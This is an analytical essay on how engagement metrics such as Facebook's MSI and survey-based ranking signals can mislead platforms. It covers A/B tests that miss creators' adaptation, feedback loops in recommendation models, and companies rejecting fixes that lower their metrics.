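Suppose a platform tests a comment weight of 30 on 1% of users and keeps a weight of 5 for everyone else. The publisher who could earn $3,800 from provocative posts at a weight of 30 cares about total views, so it responds to the average weight across all users, which is only 5.25. It keeps making useful posts, and both groups see them. In this example, the publisher wouldn't switch to provocative posts until more than 40% of users had the new weight.

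Once the platform launches the new weight for everyone, the publisher benefits more from provocative posts and switches to them. The 1% of users in the holdout still have the old weight, but they now see provocative posts too. If viewers value a useful post at +1 and a provocative one at −1, the launch lowers the value everyone gets by 2 points per post. The test before launch and the holdout afterward both show no difference, because the two groups always see posts by the same publisher.

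A real test would detect some of the harm, since a new weight also changes the order of existing posts. But the change in what authors post largely cancels out.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the problem as a difference between two quantities. With Y as an outcome such as retention,

true effect = E[Y if everyone has the new system] − E[Y if everyone has the old system]

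measured effect = E[Y for the test group] − E[Y for the control group]

The effect is measured while most people on the platform still have the old system, so that system still shapes authors' incentives and the models' training data.

Zheng and Zhao, of the gaming company Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before launch but consistently showed an improvement in analyses afterward. They suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format and that the recommendation system had given more exposure to content that benefited from it. Several changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao worry mainly that companies will miss good changes, but tests can also miss harm if creators respond to a change by making worse content.

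They recommend expanding a test in stages, including one where half of users have the new system. That would be enough to make the publisher in the example switch, but both halves would still see the same provocative posts, so the platform would have to compare this stage with earlier ones. An election or holiday could also explain any difference. The platform could instead launch the change in randomly chosen countries or language communities whose authors have few readers elsewhere. This test could include authors' responses, but the results would be imprecise because there are few suitable places to compare.

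Recommendation models adapt, as do content creators. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that promoted certain content on a short-video platform. The campaign produced new data showing strong demand for this content, and the recommendation algorithm learned from it. After the campaign ended, the updated algorithm reinforced the engagement patterns the campaign was meant to reduce. An evaluation that treated the algorithm as fixed would have missed this effect.

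Some harms are even harder to measure. If a platform damages democracy, the damage affects both groups in an experiment, as well as people who don't use the platform. Narayanan points out that people in the test group wouldn't necessarily leave at a higher rate than anyone else, even if the experiment lasted for years.

### Judging repairs by the faulty metric

Even when Facebook's staff identified a problem, the company could reject a fix because it lowered MSI. The more undeserved points a fix removed, the worse it looked. In the earlier example, an argument among strangers scored 330 points and a family photo scored 180. Replacing the argument with the photo would lower MSI by 150 points, or 45%, even if everyone preferred the photo.

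According to Anna Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg's condition for a broader fix was that it must not materially reduce MSI. A drop in MSI could have been a good reason to reject a proposal, because some of the lost interactions might have been conversations between friends. The difficulty was that MSI couldn't show how many were.

Facebook reasoned the same way about other metrics. In early 2021, it trained models to identify posts that users would consider "bad for the world." According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the first successful version reduced objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one. The company judged this survey-based fix by retention, which it valued for its own sake.

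Staff incentives can reinforce the problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance metrics closely to engagement. A product team judged this way has much the same incentive as a publisher, since it can succeed by producing more of what the company counts. Cameron and colleagues list a leaked note about how much "spammy" posting contributed to MSI, with a "multi-group picker" mentioned in its title. If the picker was a tool for posting to several groups at once, as the name suggests, it could have raised MSI without making any interaction more meaningful, which would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

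To avoid judging a repair by a flawed metric, a company can correct the metric first, as Facebook planned to do by no longer counting one-character comments. It can also judge the repair by a measure that the ranking system doesn't optimize.

### Sampled surveys and weighted interactions

YouTube's surveys and Facebook's MSI were both attempts to measure value, but they are vulnerable to different problems.

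| | Weighted interactions | Predicted survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Anyone who chooses to interact, often repeatedly | A random sample of users, most of whom don't answer |
| What authors can see | Comments and shares on each post | Usually neither the answers nor the predictions |
| Largest possible error | Unlimited, unless the company sets a cap | Limited by the rating scale |
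| Correcting a misleading signal | Staff change its weight | New answers can retrain the model |
| Harm to people other than the viewer | Not counted | Not counted, unless the survey asks about it |

Random sampling makes surveys harder for authors to manipulate. Under Facebook's 2018 rules, an author who pays 1,000 strangers to write long comments on a post can add 9,000 points to its score. If the platform shows a survey after 0.5% of views, as Kuaishou does, only about five of those strangers will receive one.

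Those five answers could still matter because ordinary viewers rarely respond. If 2% of them answer the surveys they receive, 50,000 views produce only five answers. A platform that ranked each video by its average rating would therefore be fairly easy to manipulate, but five answers would have much less influence on a model that learns from ratings of many thousands of videos.

Authors can also influence a model that, like Meta's True Interest, estimates survey answers from other predicted actions. If shares tend to accompany high ratings, an author who finds a new way to attract shares may also raise the post's predicted rating. But if viewers dislike the result, later surveys will show it, and retraining can reduce the weight the model gives shares. MSI's weights, by contrast, stayed the same until staff changed them. How quickly a survey model adjusts depends on how many answers it receives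 and how often the company retrains it.

Survey-based metrics are still distorted by response bias, which weighting only partly corrects, and by errors in the model that predicts survey answers. A company can also choose a survey question that suits its other goals, as Meta did with Retentive Relevance.

The hardest problem is content that viewers enjoy but that harms someone else. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* separates low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as hate speech and partisan attacks. Low-quality content tends to drive users away, so companies that want to keep them have a reason to demote it. Sensitive content often attracts users, and to platforms' disappointment, people express fairly positive attitudes toward it in surveys. Predicting each viewer's satisfaction more accurately could therefore lead platforms to show more of it.

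Asking users whether a post is good for the world can reveal some of this harm. But users may not know that a claim is false or whom it will hurt, and they may judge political posts by whether they agree with them.

### Was MSI a value metric?

One objection to using MSI as a warning is that it was an engagement metric under a new name, so we can learn little from its failure about real measures of value. Narayanan calls it Facebook's engagement metric. Mosseri acknowledged that Facebook was already ranking posts by reactions, comments and shares, and Hagey and Horwitz report that it adopted MSI partly to reverse a decline in those actions.

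This objection is largely right about the formula, which counted actions without measuring whether a particular interaction was meaningful. The relationship multipliers were a partial exception. Narayanan interprets them as a deliberate attempt to favor friends and family, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

Facebook also measured comment quality more directly, in a 2019 survey that asked people in 20 countries whether a comment was "high or low quality." Cunningham and colleagues report that comments with better ratings were less likely to involve bullying or incivility and more likely to receive "love" reactions. Models that used the ratings reportedly worked well in languages other than English. Facebook could have used such ratings to give friendly comments more weight than hostile ones. MSI's failure to distinguish them therefore shows a weakness in counting comments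 and doesn't count against surveys.

The objection is weaker for how publishers and companies respond to a metric. Publishers will try to raise any score that brings them readers, and employees have reason to protect any number they are judged by. Predicted satisfaction would create the same incentives if a company made it a goal. Surveys can make the score harder for publishers to manipulate, but executives can still reject a fix because it lowers predicted satisfaction.
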